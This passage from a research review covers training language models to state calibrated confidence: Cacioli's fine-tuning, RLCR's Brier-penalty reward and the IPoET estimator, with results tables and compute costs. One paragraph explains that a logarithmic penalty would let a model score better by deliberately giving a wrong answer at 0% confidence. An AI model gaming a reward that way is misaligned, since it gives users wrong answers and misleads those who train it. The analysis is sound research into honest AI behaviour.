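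The trained model's stated confidence was almost always 95% or 5%. Its answers were right 77.1% of the time at 95% confidence and 22.3% of the time at 5%. Its confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was poorly calibrated, though relabeling the two values as 77% and 22% could correct this. Accuracy still fell to 49.7%, so the training changed the answers as well as the confidence.

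Results on MMLU, which was not part of the training, are harder to interpret. AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, and accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. The shuffled control's accuracy was 56.1%, but only 66 of its 498 replies were in a gradable form, compared with 470 for the trained model. A change in how the model writes its answers may therefore explain much of the accuracy gain.

Cacioli also used an answer key to count *correct* samples, rather than measuring only how often the samples agreed. Ten identical wrong answers agree perfectly, but he gave them a target of 5%. The ten-sample score he reports therefore has an AUROC of 0.999, which no user could get from agreement alone. The answer key probably helps training, because a model taught to state its raw agreement would learn to be confident in its repeated mistakes.

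### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct approach. The usual reward for reasoning models encourages guessing, as most benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

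R = z − (q − z)².

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 50%, stating 50% gives an expected reward of 0.25, while stating 95% gives about 0.05.

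Not every penalty works. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that honestly reports 50% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs of text, sometimes with the relevant ones removed, so the model mainly learned to judge whether it had enough evidence rather than whether it could recall a fact. They then tested it on six other datasets, including TriviaQA, SimpleQA, and tests of mathematics and common sense.

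Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, argue that a separate estimator can convey a model's confidence better than words. The estimator is a second copy of the model that reads the question and the full reply, and converts its final internal state into a probability. Their method, IPoET, alternates between training the two models. It first trains the answering model with a reward for correct answers, minus the estimator's squared error, which encourages reasoning that makes the model's correctness easier to judge. It then trains the estimator on the new replies. A third round of training added little.

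The table shows both studies' results after training on HotpotQA. "Ordinary RL" rewards only correct answers, and "Cal. error" is the expected calibration error.

| Model and training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Cal. error | Six other sets, accuracy | AUROC | Cal. error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
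| Qwen2.5 7B, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary RL | 62.2% | 0.52 | 0.38 | 62.3% | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 8B, RLCR | 61.0% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 61.4% | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary RL and estimator | 62.2% | 0.76 | 0.09 | 62.3% | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 8B, IPoET | 63.3% | 0.80 | 0.11 | 62.3% | 0.74 | 0.15 |

RLCR made stated confidence much more informative with little or no loss of accuracy, and some of the benefit carried over to other datasets, though calibration carried over less well. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model still sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Training on mathematics also transferred less well than training on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.60 on other subjects. A short phase of fine-tuning on written examples raised this to 0.66, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

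Most of IPoET's lead over RLCR comes from having an estimator at all. Adding one to ordinary RL raised the AUROC on the six other sets from 0.52 to 0.72, and IPoET's alternating training added another 0.014. Damani and colleagues had found that trained classifiers did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar questions. Xu and colleagues think overtraining may explain why the results differ, because their estimator's Brier score on unfamiliar questions worsened from 0.184 to 0.258 when they trained it longer.

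IPoET's confidence number comes from the estimator and never appears in the reply, so the method does not teach a model to state its confidence. It is more evidence that models' internal states contain information missing from their stated percentages. Xu and colleagues also asked four commercial models for their confidence on HotpotQA, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.67 for Claude Haiku 4.5. IPoET had the advantage of training on that dataset, and none of the four is its developer's strongest model, but the results show that newer models do not automatically state informative confidence.

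### Ten samples or one statement

Getting a confidence statement from a model trained to give one takes far fewer tokens than sampling ten answers. On the six other datasets, Damani and colleagues' ordinary RL model used an average of 142 tokens per answer, so ten answers would take about 1,420. The RLCR model used 300 tokens, including a written analysis of its uncertainty. Without the analysis it used 179, about an eighth as many as ten answers, but its calibration error rose from 0.21 to 0.26.

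IPoET needs a second model of the same size in memory, but this model, the estimator, reads each reply once instead of generating text. IPoET took 500 seconds on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, compared with 555 for RLCR.

Training also takes compute. Cacioli generated 20,000 answers to set his targets. The trained model needs nine fewer samples per question, so it would save that many answers after about 2,200 questions, not counting the compute for fine-tuning. Training IPoET took about 15 hours on eight data-centre GPUs. Anyone can ask a model the same question ten times, but only a developer, or someone with an open model and labelled questions, can do this training.

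None of the three training studies compares its method with plain agreement among ten answers from the same model, so it is unclear how much reliability is lost by using less computation. Clustered self-assessment also reduces the computation needed, but without any training. With Qwen2.5 32B, it used two extra answers and one more token, and was competitive with methods that used up to sixteen extra answers.
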